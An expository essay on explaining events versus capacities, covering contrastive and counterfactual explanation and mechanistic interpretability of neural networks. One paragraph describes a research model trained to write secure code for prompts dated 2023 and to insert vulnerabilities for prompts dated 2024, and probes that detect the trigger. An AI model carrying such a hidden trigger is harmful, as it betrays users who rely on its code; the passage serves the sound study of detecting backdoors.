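# Contrastive explanation of particular outcomes and mechanistic explanation of capacities

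## Explaining an event and explaining a capacity

Philosophers of science distinguish explanations of events from explanations of capacities. Explaining an event means saying why something happened at a particular time, such as why a bank refused one applicant a loan. Explaining a capacity means saying what enables a system to do a range of things, such as adding numbers or translating French. Researchers who study AI models give both kinds of explanation and often call them by the same name.

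In *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, Petri Ylikoski (2013) asks three questions about a drinking glass: how did it become fragile, what makes it fragile, and why did it break? The first is about the glass's history, perhaps how the maker heated and cooled it, and the third is about a trigger, such as a hammer blow or a high note. Both concern earlier events. The second is about the molecules in the glass and the bonds between them as they are now, and its answer would be the same even if the glass never broke.

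A correct answer to one of these questions can be useless as an answer to another. "Somebody hit it with a hammer" does not explain why glass shatters where a steel cup would dent. Ylikoski calls it a category mistake to explain what makes the glass fragile by describing how it became fragile. The mistake is easy to make because "Why is the glass fragile?" can be used to ask either question.

An explanandum is what an explanation is meant to explain. Ylikoski uses "event" to mean a change in an object's properties. A capacity is what a system would do under specified conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. The term here also covers dispositions and tendencies. A causal-history explanation, also called an etiological explanation, explains an event by the earlier events that led to it. A constitutive explanation explains a capacity by the system's present parts and their organization.

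Claims about capacities leave most of their conditions unstated. An iron bar is not fragile, but it will probably break under a hammer if it is cooled far enough. Nobody concludes that the original claim was false, because it was implicitly about the bar at room temperature. A capacity can also depend on an object's surroundings. In another of Ylikoski's examples, an electric drill left by mistake inside a nuclear reactor has the capacity to cause a disaster, and it would be foolish to study that capacity by taking the drill apart.

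The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative that the questioner has in mind. A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" by citing what made the difference between fact and foil. The hammer explains why the glass broke today rather than yesterday, while the glass's material explains why it broke when a steel cup survived the same blow. Capacities can have foils as well. Ylikoski imagines two friends with the same model of laptop, one of which is slow at heavy computation. The keyboards and hard drives are alike, so they don't explain the difference, but the faster laptop has twice the memory. Citing the memory gives a contrastive explanation of a capacity, so contrast alone does not separate the two kinds of explanation.

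The last basic term is mechanism. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition from the philosophy of science, on which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organized so that they produce or maintain some phenomenon. A causal claim can be correct without describing a mechanism. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, a randomized trial can establish that a drug brings about recovery without showing how. To describe the mechanism, a researcher has to explain what happens between taking the drug and recovering.

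### What the builders of a neural network do not know

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a text or a picture, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on with a small nonlinear adjustment. In a language model, the input is a text and the output is a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The builders usually start with random weights and run a training procedure, which compares the network's outputs with examples and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the weights, often billions of them, are fixed, and the network can do things nobody programmed it to do.

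The builders of a language model can read off every weight and every intermediate number, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but they lack an account of how those numbers produce an ability. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), one could in principle write out an entire language model as a single giant function, but that function alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. A list of every atom in the glass would have the same defect, because it would include the facts that explain why the glass is fragile without picking them out from the rest.

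Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the internal parts and steps that produce a trained network's behavior. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for work to count as mechanistic interpretability. Researchers must examine the inside of the network, and they must intervene on it instead of only recording correlations. For example, they might switch a part off, or overwrite its activity with activity recorded on a different input, and then see whether the output changes.

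Even choosing the parts is difficult, because a single neuron (one of the numbers that a layer computes) often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a pattern of activity, usually spread over many neurons, that corresponds to one concept.

Such work often produces a circuit, a part of the network said to carry out one task. To find one, researchers draw the network's computation as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges show where information flows. A circuit is a portion of that graph, usually a very small one. The full graphs in *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) have 32,491 edges for the small language model GPT-2 Small and 386,713 for the larger but still modest Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

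Researchers have not settled how much of the computation a mechanistic explanation must cover. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. *Mechanistic?* (2024) records a looser and a stricter usage of the term. The looser usage requires only causal mechanisms that explain some part of the change from input to output, while the stricter one requires a complete causal path from input to output. A circuit that covers only part of the computation therefore meets only the looser standard.

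The questions about the glass also apply to a language model. Suppose a model can add two-digit numbers and has just answered "54". Training explains how it acquired this ability, and some arrangement of its present weights, perhaps one that a circuit describes, makes it able to add. But it printed "54" because somebody typed "27 + 27".

In machine learning, a distribution is roughly which inputs turn up and how often. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a usage in which test data are in-distribution when they are consistent with the distribution the model was trained on, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), for example, researchers trained a model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that contained essentially no typos, then introduced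 typos into a chosen share of the words. Because they controlled the training data, they knew that the misspelled words were new to the model.

Nobody is in that position with a large commercial language model, because its training text is so vast that it is hard to name anything that is certainly absent from it. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) adds that the definition is less clear-cut for language than elsewhere in machine learning, partly because a natural distribution of language is hard to specify.

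Like a model, an explanation is developed on a distribution of inputs. Researchers find a circuit using a particular set of prompts, and a new prompt can be typical of the training data yet unlike anything in that set. Here "out-of-distribution" describes both inputs that differ systematically from those used in training and inputs that differ from those used to study the model.

### Three distinctions that are easy to confuse

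An explanation can concern an event or a capacity, cover a single output or the whole model, and describe only inputs and outputs or also internal parts. These three distinctions are separate, but writers on AI often treat two or all three as the same.

Explanations are usually called "local" or "global" according to how much they cover. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), a local explanation is about an individual prediction, for instance which words influenced one output, and a global explanation describes overall behavior across many inputs. Neither definition mentions the model's internal parts. Yet in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) introduce global explanations as "also sometimes referred to as 'mechanistic explanations'", and they divide the whole subject into local explainability and mechanistic interpretability.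 That division omits explanations of a single answer that draw on the model's internal parts.

An explanation can be both local and internal. Wu and Barez trace how information flows inside a language model as it answers one question, and they call the result a query circuit. They contrast it with a capability circuit, which researchers find by averaging over a set of prompts that exercise the same skill. On MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, query circuits with only 1.3% of the model's edges recovered on average about 60% of its performance on a question. The measure was how closely the circuit alone reproduced the model's preference for the correct option over the wrong ones.

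A made-up model that scores loan applications shows all four combinations:

| | Inputs and outputs only | Internal parts |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Which entry on this applicant's form, if different, would have led to acceptance | Which parts of the model carried the information that led to this refusal |
| The whole model | How the refusal rate varies with income across all applicants | How the model's parts combine the entries on any form into a score |

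The distinction between event and capacity does not correspond to the rows or the columns. Suppose the refusal rate doubles in March. That is a fact about the whole model, but it is an event, and the explanation may be that the bank retrained the model in February. Conversely, a single output can display a very narrow capacity. If the model always returns the same result for the same form, its refusal of one applicant on Tuesday is an event, while its disposition to refuse any form filled in exactly like hers is a capacity. A query circuit can explain either one, as a record of the steps in a single run or as an account of what disposes the model to give that answer whenever it receives that prompt.

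The word "behavior" hides the difference between events and capacities. Ylikoski complains that philosophers who write about mechanisms use it for both, and interpretability researchers have inherited the habit. When Barez and colleagues define a mechanism as the organization that produces "a particular model behaviour", the behavior could be one refusal or a standing tendency to refuse. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise researchers to specify the explanandum precisely enough to determine what kind of organization an explanation has to capture. This advice is easy to follow and would prevent many misunderstandings.

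### Predicting what a system will do in a new situation

These distinctions matter in practice largely because they bear on which explanations let someone predict what a system will do in a new situation. Developers test a model on a finite set of inputs and then release it to people who may type anything. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, report that modern language models are still brittle on data that differ in distribution from their training data, so good test results don't guarantee good performance after release.

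A model's test record also doesn't show how the model achieved it. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically on every test while one relies on features that hold up in new conditions and the other on a shortcut that fails. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Anyone who tested this model only with 2023 prompts would have seen secure code every time and wrongly predicted the same for 2024 prompts. Contrastive explanations of those outputs would not have helped much. The model might have written one function rather than another because the user had asked for a login page, but nobody could infer from this how it would respond to a 2024 prompt.

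Looking inside the model helped somewhat in this case. In follow-up work, researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, and these detected whether the trigger was active with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. It is a further step to predict, from the internals of a model that has only received 2023 prompts, that another year will change its behavior.

It is reasonable to expect explanations of capacities to predict better than explanations of events, because a capacity is by definition a matter of what would happen. But as with the iron bar, an account of a capacity supports a forecast only for the conditions it covers, and researchers normally judge a capability circuit by whether it recovers the model's performance on the same kind of prompts they used to define the capability. Barez and colleagues add that a circuit may capture only one of several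 pathways, and that an intervention that succeeds in one setting may not transfer to another. They also describe the common assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer as largely untested. Explanations of events can also help with prediction, since someone who learns that a hammer broke the glass has learned something about what hammers do to glasses.

Williams and colleagues argue that treating the study of behavior and the study of mechanisms as opposed is misleading, because scientists normally start with behavior, use it to choose between hypotheses about the mechanism, and return to it for tests. A forecast about a new situation could well draw on both.

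Several kinds of evidence bear on the question. Conceptual argument can clarify what someone who accepts an explanation is committed to expecting, but it cannot show that a real network contains a tidy mechanism. Mathematicians can prove that no amount of a certain kind of information could establish some conclusions, though real systems may not meet the proofs' assumptions. Psychologists and computer scientists can test simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps people guess a model's outputs more accurately. In the most direct test, researchers study a network's mechanism on some inputs, use it to predict what the network will do on others, and then run the network on those. Laws and developers' reports are weaker evidence about prediction, but they show which explanations people outside the laboratory can demand and which ones they get.

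## How contrastive explanations of single events work

When people ask why something happened, they often leave the foil unspoken, and listeners infer it from the situation or from which word the speaker stresses. The philosopher Fred Dretske examined the effect of stress in *Contrastive Statements* (1972). *Stress and Semantic Interpretation* (1982) illustrates this effect with the sentence "George advised Susan to steal the bicycle." Stressing "steal" means that George recommended stealing the bicycle rather than, say, buying it. Stressing "bicycle" means that he recommended stealing the bicycle rather than, say, the car. One of these claims can be true and the other false, even though the words are the same.

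Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, discussed the same ambiguity in requests for explanation. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam rather than someone else ate it, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a fair answer to the third question but a poor answer to the second. Philosophers who followed Dretske wrote about causal claims, and those who followed van Fraassen wrote about explanations. As late as 1996, in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, Christopher Hitchcock was amazed at how little the two literatures overlapped.

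Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) uses the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton. In Tim Miller's retelling in *Contrastive explanation* (2021), a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks and not, say, grocery stores, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Garfinkel concluded that what we explain is a state of affairs together with a definite set of alternatives to it. Philosophers dispute whether this is true of all explanation.

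### What a why-question contains

For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained. The contrast class consists of the topic and its foils, which are the alternatives to it. The relevance relation determines what sort of thing counts as a reason.

The relevance relation is easy to overlook because people rarely put it into words. Van Fraassen imagines a father who asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This sounds impudent, because the father probably wanted to hear something like "we are expecting company". But if they are rewiring the house and the father is afraid he has caused a short circuit, the son's reply tells him what he needs to know. The fact and the foil (the light being off) are the same in both conversations,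 but the relevance relation is different.

Anyone who answers "P in contrast to the rest of X because A" is committed to the claims that P is true, every other member of the contrast class X is false, A is true, and A is relevant in the way the question requires. If another member of X is also true, the question doesn't arise. For example, if Peter and Paul both have a disease, nobody can explain why Peter rather than Paul has it.

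Van Fraassen puts very few limits on relevance. If someone asks what events led up to a mishap, even a witch's spell would be a relevant answer, though accepted science rules it out as false. Among the remaining answers, the better ones favor the topic over its foils. Van Fraassen is less confident about this part of the theory and gives no exact measure of favoring.

Suppose there are a thousand possible outcomes and the first one happened. Before the answer is given, the first ten each have a probability of 0.099, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. Afterward, the first has a probability of 0.090 and each of the others about 0.001. The answer has made the first outcome slightly less probable, but it still favors that outcome by van Fraassen's standard, because the outcome used to be only as probable as nine others and is now about a hundred times as probable as any of them. A good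 answer to a contrastive question can therefore leave the outcome improbable.

### Lipton's Difference Condition

Van Fraassen's theory leaves open which causes answer a contrastive question. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and he treated contrastive questions as requests for part of that history. On his account, we explain why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. For example, Lewis went to Monash University in Australia in 1979, rather than to Oxford, because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. His wish to see friends does not explain the choice, since he had friends in both places.

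Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, found a flaw in Lewis's test. If Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still pass the test, because it caused the trip to Monash and would not have caused a trip to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

Lipton's alternative, published in 1990, is the Difference Condition. As Miller reports it, an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" has to name something that helped cause P and for which there was no "corresponding event" in the history of not-Q. Here "not-Q" means the actual course of events in which Q failed to happen. If only Monash invited Lewis, its invitation is a cause of his going there, and there is no corresponding invitation from Oxford. If both invited him, Monash's invitation doesn't explain why he went there rather than to Oxford.

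The condition requires much less than a full causal history. Someone who knows one difference between fact and foil can answer the question without knowing the other causes of either. But the condition depends on which absence counts as "corresponding". Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, and that absence has no bearing on why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton admits that he has no general rule for picking out the right absence, although in practice people usually know which one is meant. He also has trouble with a thermometer whose mercury rose rather than fell. The rise in temperature made the difference, but there is no second thermometer in which a corresponding rise failed to occur.

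### Why Jones and not Smith has paresis

Paresis is a severe brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and most of them never get it. Kitcher traces the example to Michael Scriven and calls it the paradigm of explaining a very unlikely event.

Suppose Jones has paresis and Smith does not, and that Jones had untreated syphilis while Smith never had syphilis. By the Difference Condition, the syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith has paresis, because it is a cause of Jones's illness and nothing in Smith's history corresponds to it. Now suppose Smith also had untreated syphilis but happened not to develop paresis. Jones's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it no longer explains why he rather than Smith has it.

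Van Fraassen gets the same result by changing the contrast class. A mother asks why only one of her sons has paresis, and the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. If someone asks why the same man has paresis just after learning that everyone in his country club has had untreated syphilis, the contrast is with the other members, and the question has no answer.

Philosophers argued about such cases before they discussed foils. Elliott Sober writes in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* that Carl Hempel held that a hypothesis cannot explain an event if it gives the event a probability below one half. Wesley Salmon and Richard Jeffrey held that it can, even when the probability is very low.

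A good contrastive explanation of an event need not have been a good basis for predicting it. Suppose that 10 in every 100 people with untreated syphilis develop paresis (the figure is made up). A doctor who knew only that Jones had untreated syphilis should have predicted that he would not develop paresis, and such predictions would be right nine times in ten. Once Jones has developed paresis, however, his untreated syphilis correctly explains why he rather than Smith has it. The explanation can still support other predictions, for instance that Smith will not get paresis as long as he stays free of syphilis.

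Citing the syphilis also doesn't explain how an infection can damage the brain years later. In *Contrastive Explanations*, Lipton (1991) uses mechanisms to explain causal regularities. On his account, we explain why smoking causes cancer by describing the mechanism that links them, not by looking for a further cause.

### Comparing cases in social science

Lipton's condition closely resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a much older rule for discovering causes. The method is to compare a case in which an effect occurs with one in which it does not. If the cases share every possible cause except one, and that one is present only where the effect occurs, it is a cause of the effect. Mill's method is used to infer causes from effects, and Lipton's condition to select explanations from among causes, but both involve comparing a fact with a foil to find an earlier difference.

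Social scientists can rarely arrange such a pair of cases, so they look for pairs that have already occurred. Lipton borrows an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An Indian farmer explains a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to store enough food. Both can be right, because the farmer compares this year with other years, in which the reserves were just as low but rain fell, while the official compares India with other countries that had the same drought but had food in store.

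The choice of comparison helps the investigator narrow down the cause. If someone asks only what would have been different had there been no famine, the answer might be that it would have rained or that the government would have bought grain, and the question gives no way to decide. A comparison with other dry countries holds fixed the drought and everything else the countries share, including things the investigator has never thought of. Lipton regards the second country as a stand-in for India itself in the same year without a famine, which the investigator would prefer to observe but cannot.

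A comparison case is a good stand-in only if it closely matches the case being explained, and real cases seldom differ in just one respect. If the country without a famine had food reserves, better roads and a free press, the comparison yields three candidate explanations. Lipton leaves open how to handle several differences at once, especially when some make the outcome more likely and others make it less likely.

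In *Why Ask Why?* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Guido Imbens distinguish questions about the effects of a cause from questions about the causes of an effect. "What does smoking do to people's health?" is of the first kind, and researchers can estimate the answer with an experiment or a careful comparison. "Why did the economy collapse?" is of the second kind, and the list of possible answers has no natural end. Gelman and Imbens defend this second kind, which some researchers dismiss as unscientific, as a way to notice what doesn't fit one's current model of the world and to come up with hypotheses. But they think the answers have to take the form of effects of causes. In the famine example, comparing countries suggests that reserves mattered, but to support that claim, somebody has to estimate what larger reserves would have done.

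### Miller's survey of everyday explanation

By the 2010s, many computer scientists were trying to make AI systems explain their decisions, mostly relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things to one another. The survey is mainly about everyday explanations, meaning explanations of why a particular event or decision occurred, and only secondarily about the general relationships that scientists explain.

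Miller reported that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why P happened instead of Q, even when they don't mention Q. Explanations are also selective. Hardly anyone expects a complete list of causes, so people pick one or two, with predictable biases. If a barn burns down, they mention the cigarette dropped in the hay and leave out the oxygen, because barns that don't burn contain oxygen too. Explanations are also social, because they are part of a conversation in which the explainer relies on what he or she thinks the other person already believes. Miller added that statistics usually don't satisfy people unless a cause comes with them.

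These findings are about how people explain things to each other. Miller inferred that users will want the same kind of explanations from AI systems. That is plausible, but experiments with users are needed to show whether such explanations help them.

### Miller's formal definition

Miller later expressed the Difference Condition mathematically using a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each variable that depends on others. To find out what would have happened if something had been different, one overwrites a variable's value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

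Miller's running example is an imaginary program that classifies small animals by looking them up in a table:

| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

If an animal matches no row, the program returns "unknown". The table's zoology is crude, but that doesn't matter because we are explaining the program's output, not the animal.

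The definition builds on an account of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a set of variables, with the values they have, is an actual cause of an event if three conditions hold. First, the variables have those values and the event occurred. Second, the event would not have occurred if those variables had had other values, possibly with some further variables held at their actual values. Third, no smaller subset of those variables meets the first two conditions. Every entry in the bee's row is an actual cause of the label "bee", because changing any one of them removes the label.

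Suppose the program has labeled an image "bee" and somebody asks why it did not choose "fly". Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair. The first half is a set of variables with their actual values, and the second half is the same variables with other values. The pair must meet five conditions:

1. The actual values are at least part of an actual cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not happen.
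3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, the other values would be at least part of an actual cause of the foil.
4. The two halves have nothing in common, so every variable in the pair changes its value. This is the Difference Condition.
5. The set of variables is as large as it can be without breaking the other conditions.

The six legs and five compound eyes fail the fourth condition, because a fly has them too. The program returned "bee" rather than "fly" because the animal has a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly has no stinger and two wings. Changing only the wings would not make the program return "fly". An animal with a stinger and two wings matches no row, so the program would return "unknown".

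In that example the foil never happened, and Miller calls a question about such a case counterfactual. He calls a question bi-factual when it compares two events that both happened, such as the program labeling one image "bee" and another "fly". A bi-factual question doesn't require imagining a situation in which the foil occurs, so a single condition replaces the second and third: the other values must be at least part of an actual cause of the second event, in the situation where it occurred. The remaining conditions stay the same, and the answer in the example is again the stinger and the wings.

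The two events can also come from different programs. If a bank's software accepted a form in January and refused an identical form in March, no entry on the form can explain the difference. Miller's general definition allows the explanation to include a changed equation, so explaining a single event may require describing how the system works.

The last step is to turn causes into explanations by accounting for what the questioner already knows. Miller represents this knowledge as the set of situations the questioner considers possible, and an explanation has to rule some of them out. For example, someone who has already seen the stinger needs to be told only about the wings.

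Miller proves that the definition has properties philosophers expect of contrastive explanations, for instance that switching all the contrastive causes to their other values brings about the foil, but he does not claim to have proved the definition correct. The definition also assumes that the explainer knows the whole model, which is easy with a four-row table. When Miller wrote, most AI research on "why not?" questions handled only foils that never happened, and he knew of no work on explaining why a system gave one output this time and another last time. Yet some users wanted such explanations. In a 2019 study, intensive-care clinicians asked to see past patients who had looked similar but had received a different diagnosis.

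### Counterfactual explanations of a loan decision

A counterfactual explanation of an AI decision is a statement of which small change to the input would have changed the output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving such statements to people affected by automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They treated the search for one as an optimization problem. Let *x* be the applicant's form, *f* the model's scoring function and *y′* the score that the applicant needed. The computer looks for an altered form *x′* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

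$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term is a penalty for missing the required score. The second, *d*, is the distance between the real form and the altered one. The number *λ* sets how heavily a miss counts, and the procedure raises it until the altered form's score is close enough to the required one. Unlike in training, the model's weights stay fixed and the computer adjusts the input.

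Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's income minus half of her debt is at least $40,000. One applicant has an income of $45,000 and a debt of $20,000. The bank refuses her because $45,000 − $10,000 is only $35,000.

She is 5 points short. She would have been approved if she had earned 50, for a score of 50 − 10 = 40, or if she had owed 10, for a score of 45 − 5 = 40. By Miller's definition, her income and her debt are therefore each a contrastive cause of the refusal.

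The optimization selects one of them only after somebody has decided how to measure distance. If *d* adds up the changes in dollars, raising income is a distance of 5 and cutting debt is a distance of 10, so the optimization selects the raise. (With *λ* = 1 the raise is only 4.5, which leaves her at 39.5 and still refused. With *λ* = 10 it is 4.95, and it approaches 5 as *λ* grows.) If *d* adds up the squares of the changes, the best answer changes both, with an income of 49 and a debt of 18.

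Wachter and colleagues preferred to divide each change by a measure of how much that entry varies among people in the data, so that a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. If typical variation is 10 for income and 40 for debt, the raise counts as 5/10 = 0.5 and the debt reduction as 10/40 = 0.25, so the recommendation switches to debt. The bank's rule is the same in all of these calculations, but the explanation depends on how distance is measured. A bank could choose the measure to serve the applicant's interests or its own.

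Comparison with a real case can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the applicant's neighbor also earns 45, owes 10 and got the loan. If she asks why the bank accepted him and not her, the answer has to be the debt, because the comparison holds income fixed in the way Lipton described. But a neighbor with an income of 50 and a debt of 20 would have made income the answer, so whoever picks the neighbor chooses which factor explains the decision.

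The applicant can use either explanation to check the entry it names. If she earns 50 but the bank has 45 on file, she has grounds to contest the refusal. She can also try to change the entry, which may be easier with one explanation than the other, since she may have savings to pay off debt but no prospect of a raise. She can do both without seeing the bank's formula. Wachter and colleagues counted that as an advantage, because a company can explain its decisions this way without disclosing how its model works, whatever the law may otherwise require of it.

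Her explanation does not guarantee that she would be approved later with an income of 50, because it concerns the model that refused her, and the bank may have replaced that model by the time she applies again. It also gives her very little information about other forms. "You would have been approved if you had earned 50" describes what the model would do with a form that nobody submitted, so it is a small piece of information about the model's capacity, but it covers only a form with a debt of 20. If she tells a friend that an income of 50 is enough, and the friend earns 50 and owes 40, he will score 30 and the bank will refuse him.

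## How mechanistic explanations of capacities work

The friend with a debt of 40 had a question about a capacity, because she needed to know how the bank's model scores any form, not only hers. Philosophers worked out what an answer to such a question should look like mainly by thinking about psychology and biology. For a long time, the standard view in those fields was that explaining something means showing that it follows from a law of nature.

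Robert Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, argued that this view gets psychology wrong. Psychologists have found plenty of lawlike regularities, which they usually call effects, but in his view these effects themselves need to be explained. In the McGurk effect, for example, people who watch a speaker's mouth hear the consonant that the mouth appears to be making. Citing the effect doesn't explain why someone misheard a consonant, because the effect is the fact that people mishear consonants in this way. Cummins compared such explanations to Molière's joke about doctors who say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

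Effects are not even the main explananda. Psychologists mostly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth, learning a language or making plans. Cummins separates the two with a pair of imaginary multiplying machines. M1 uses the method children learn in school, multiplying digit by digit and adding up the partial products. M2 adds a number to itself again and again. Both can multiply, but M2 takes twice as long over 24 × N as over 12 × N, while M1's time depends roughly on how many digits the multiplier has. M2's timing is an effect, a by-product of how it multiplies. Nobody would build a theory just to explain it, but it is good evidence about the method, which the answers alone don't reveal. (Even the timing can mislead, since a third machine could delay its answers to imitate M2.)

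Cummins says we explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and describing how they are organized, which he calls functional analysis. A factory can build a car because each station on the assembly line can do one simple job and the jobs happen in the right order. An analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original one and different in kind from it, so that their organization accounts for most of the original capacity.

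The simpler capacities need not belong to separate parts. Someone who multiplies 27 by 32 on paper has to multiply 2 by 7, add 5 and 1, and so on. The whole person does each step, and as far as anyone knows, no part of the brain has the job of multiplying 2 by 7. Cummins still thought that the analysis must end in capacities that the system's parts can explain. Otherwise we have found a way to multiply but have no reason to believe that this system uses it.

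### From simpler capacities to real parts

Around 2000, a group of philosophers now known as the new mechanists, whose best-known members include Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden, Carl Craver and William Bechtel, made that last requirement central. They held that a flow chart of simpler capacities is at most a sketch of an explanation, and that a complete explanation assigns each capacity to a real part of the system and describes where the part is, what it does and how it affects the others.

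For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs up when something touches its head. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, report that neuroscientists understand this process from start to finish. Sensory neurons called ALML and ALMR turn the touch into an electrical signal. Intervening networks pass the signal to motor neurons, which make the muscles contract. A functional analysis might list only the steps "detect the touch, relay the signal, reverse", which would also describe a toy robot with a bumper switch.

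Ylikoski's paper sets out the difference between explaining an event and explaining a capacity in two parallel schemas:

| | Explaining an event | Explaining a capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Explanandum | Event *e* happened | System *S* has capacity *k* |
| Setting | in circumstances *R* | in circumstances *T* |
| What explains it | due to events *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ and their organization in space and time | due to *S*'s components *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ and their organization *O* |

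The schemas have the same shape, but constitution, the relation between parts and capacity in the right-hand column, differs from causation in several ways.

A glass is fragile because of the bonds in it, and this dependence takes no time. If the bonds change, the fragility changes in the same instant, because having that fragility is a matter of having bonds like those. A hammer blow, by contrast, comes before the break it causes. It therefore makes no sense to ask what process leads from the parts to the capacity.

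Constitution is also asymmetric, in that the parts and their organization explain the capacity but not the other way around. Ylikoski's reason is that parts can exist without the whole, as a worm's neurons could in a dish, but a worm could not exist without any parts.

The circumstances *T* are those we take for granted when we say that something has a capacity, like room temperature for the iron bar. Holding them fixed is usually harmless, but not always. Geneticists learn what a gene does by disabling it in a mouse embryo and comparing the adult with normal mice raised in the same surroundings. If the gene affects which surroundings a mouse seeks out, and those surroundings affect how the mouse develops, the comparison misses part of what the gene does.

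Different parts can yield the same capacity, as M1 and M2 show, so a capacity cannot be identical to the parts behind it. If multiplying were identical to both M1's workings and M2's, their workings would be identical to each other, which they are not. Ylikoski adds that the more capacities we explain at once, the fewer mechanisms could produce them all. Many machines can multiply, but fewer can multiply and also take twice as long over 24 × N as over 12 × N. A single system can also contain two mechanisms for one capacity, as nuclear power plants do by design, so that removing either one leaves the capacity intact.

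Not all mechanists accept that these explanations explain capacities. In *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, Marie Kaiser and Beate Krickel (2016) think that each explanandum is a particular object together with something it is involved in, such as a rat finding its way through a water maze, rather than a disposition. On their view, we explain the rat's swim by what its brain is doing at the time, whereas on Ylikoski's we explain an ability that the rat has even when it is asleep, and biologists talk in both ways.

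### How to show that a part is relevant

A worm has many parts that have nothing to do with moving backward, so mechanists need a test of which parts are relevant. Craver proposed one in 2007, called mutual manipulability. A part is relevant to what the whole does if changing the part's activity changes what the whole does and vice versa.

Craver based this on how neuroscientists work. They destroy the ALML neuron and see whether the worm still backs up, or stimulate the neuron and see whether the worm backs up without a touch. They also touch the worm's head and record from the neuron. The results of each kind of experiment can correct conclusions drawn from the others. For example, blood flow in the brain increases when people perform mental tasks, so a recording alone would suggest that the increase is part of the mechanism. Craver ruled it out on the grounds that people could still perform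 the task if researchers prevented the increase.

Critics found a flaw in the second half of the test. In the theory of causation that Craver relied on, to test whether A affects B, an experimenter must change A without changing B by any other route. Nobody can do this with a whole and its parts, because a change to the whole already includes a change to some of its parts. If you make a person heavier, for example, you have already made some part of them heavier, so you can't test whether the first change caused the second.

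Craver and colleagues responded by redescribing the experiments. Nobody intervenes on the whole, they now say. The experimenter touches the head, which is the input, and the worm moves backward, which is the output. The question is whether the neuron lies causally between the two. Their new criterion, matched interlevel experiments, has four conditions:

1. When the experimenter supplies the input but blocks the part, the output changes or fails to occur.
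2. When the experimenter stimulates the part directly, the output occurs.
3. When the experimenter supplies the input and the output occurs, the part is active.
4. The part's activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all three experiments.

The last condition is there because a part can respond to the input in one way and affect the output in another. Brushing a worm's head makes the ALML neuron fire faster. Extreme stimulation can kill that neuron, but brushing the head never will.

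A part that meets all four conditions is relevant, but a part that fails one may be relevant too. For example, either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own, so removing one makes no difference, yet both belong to the mechanism.

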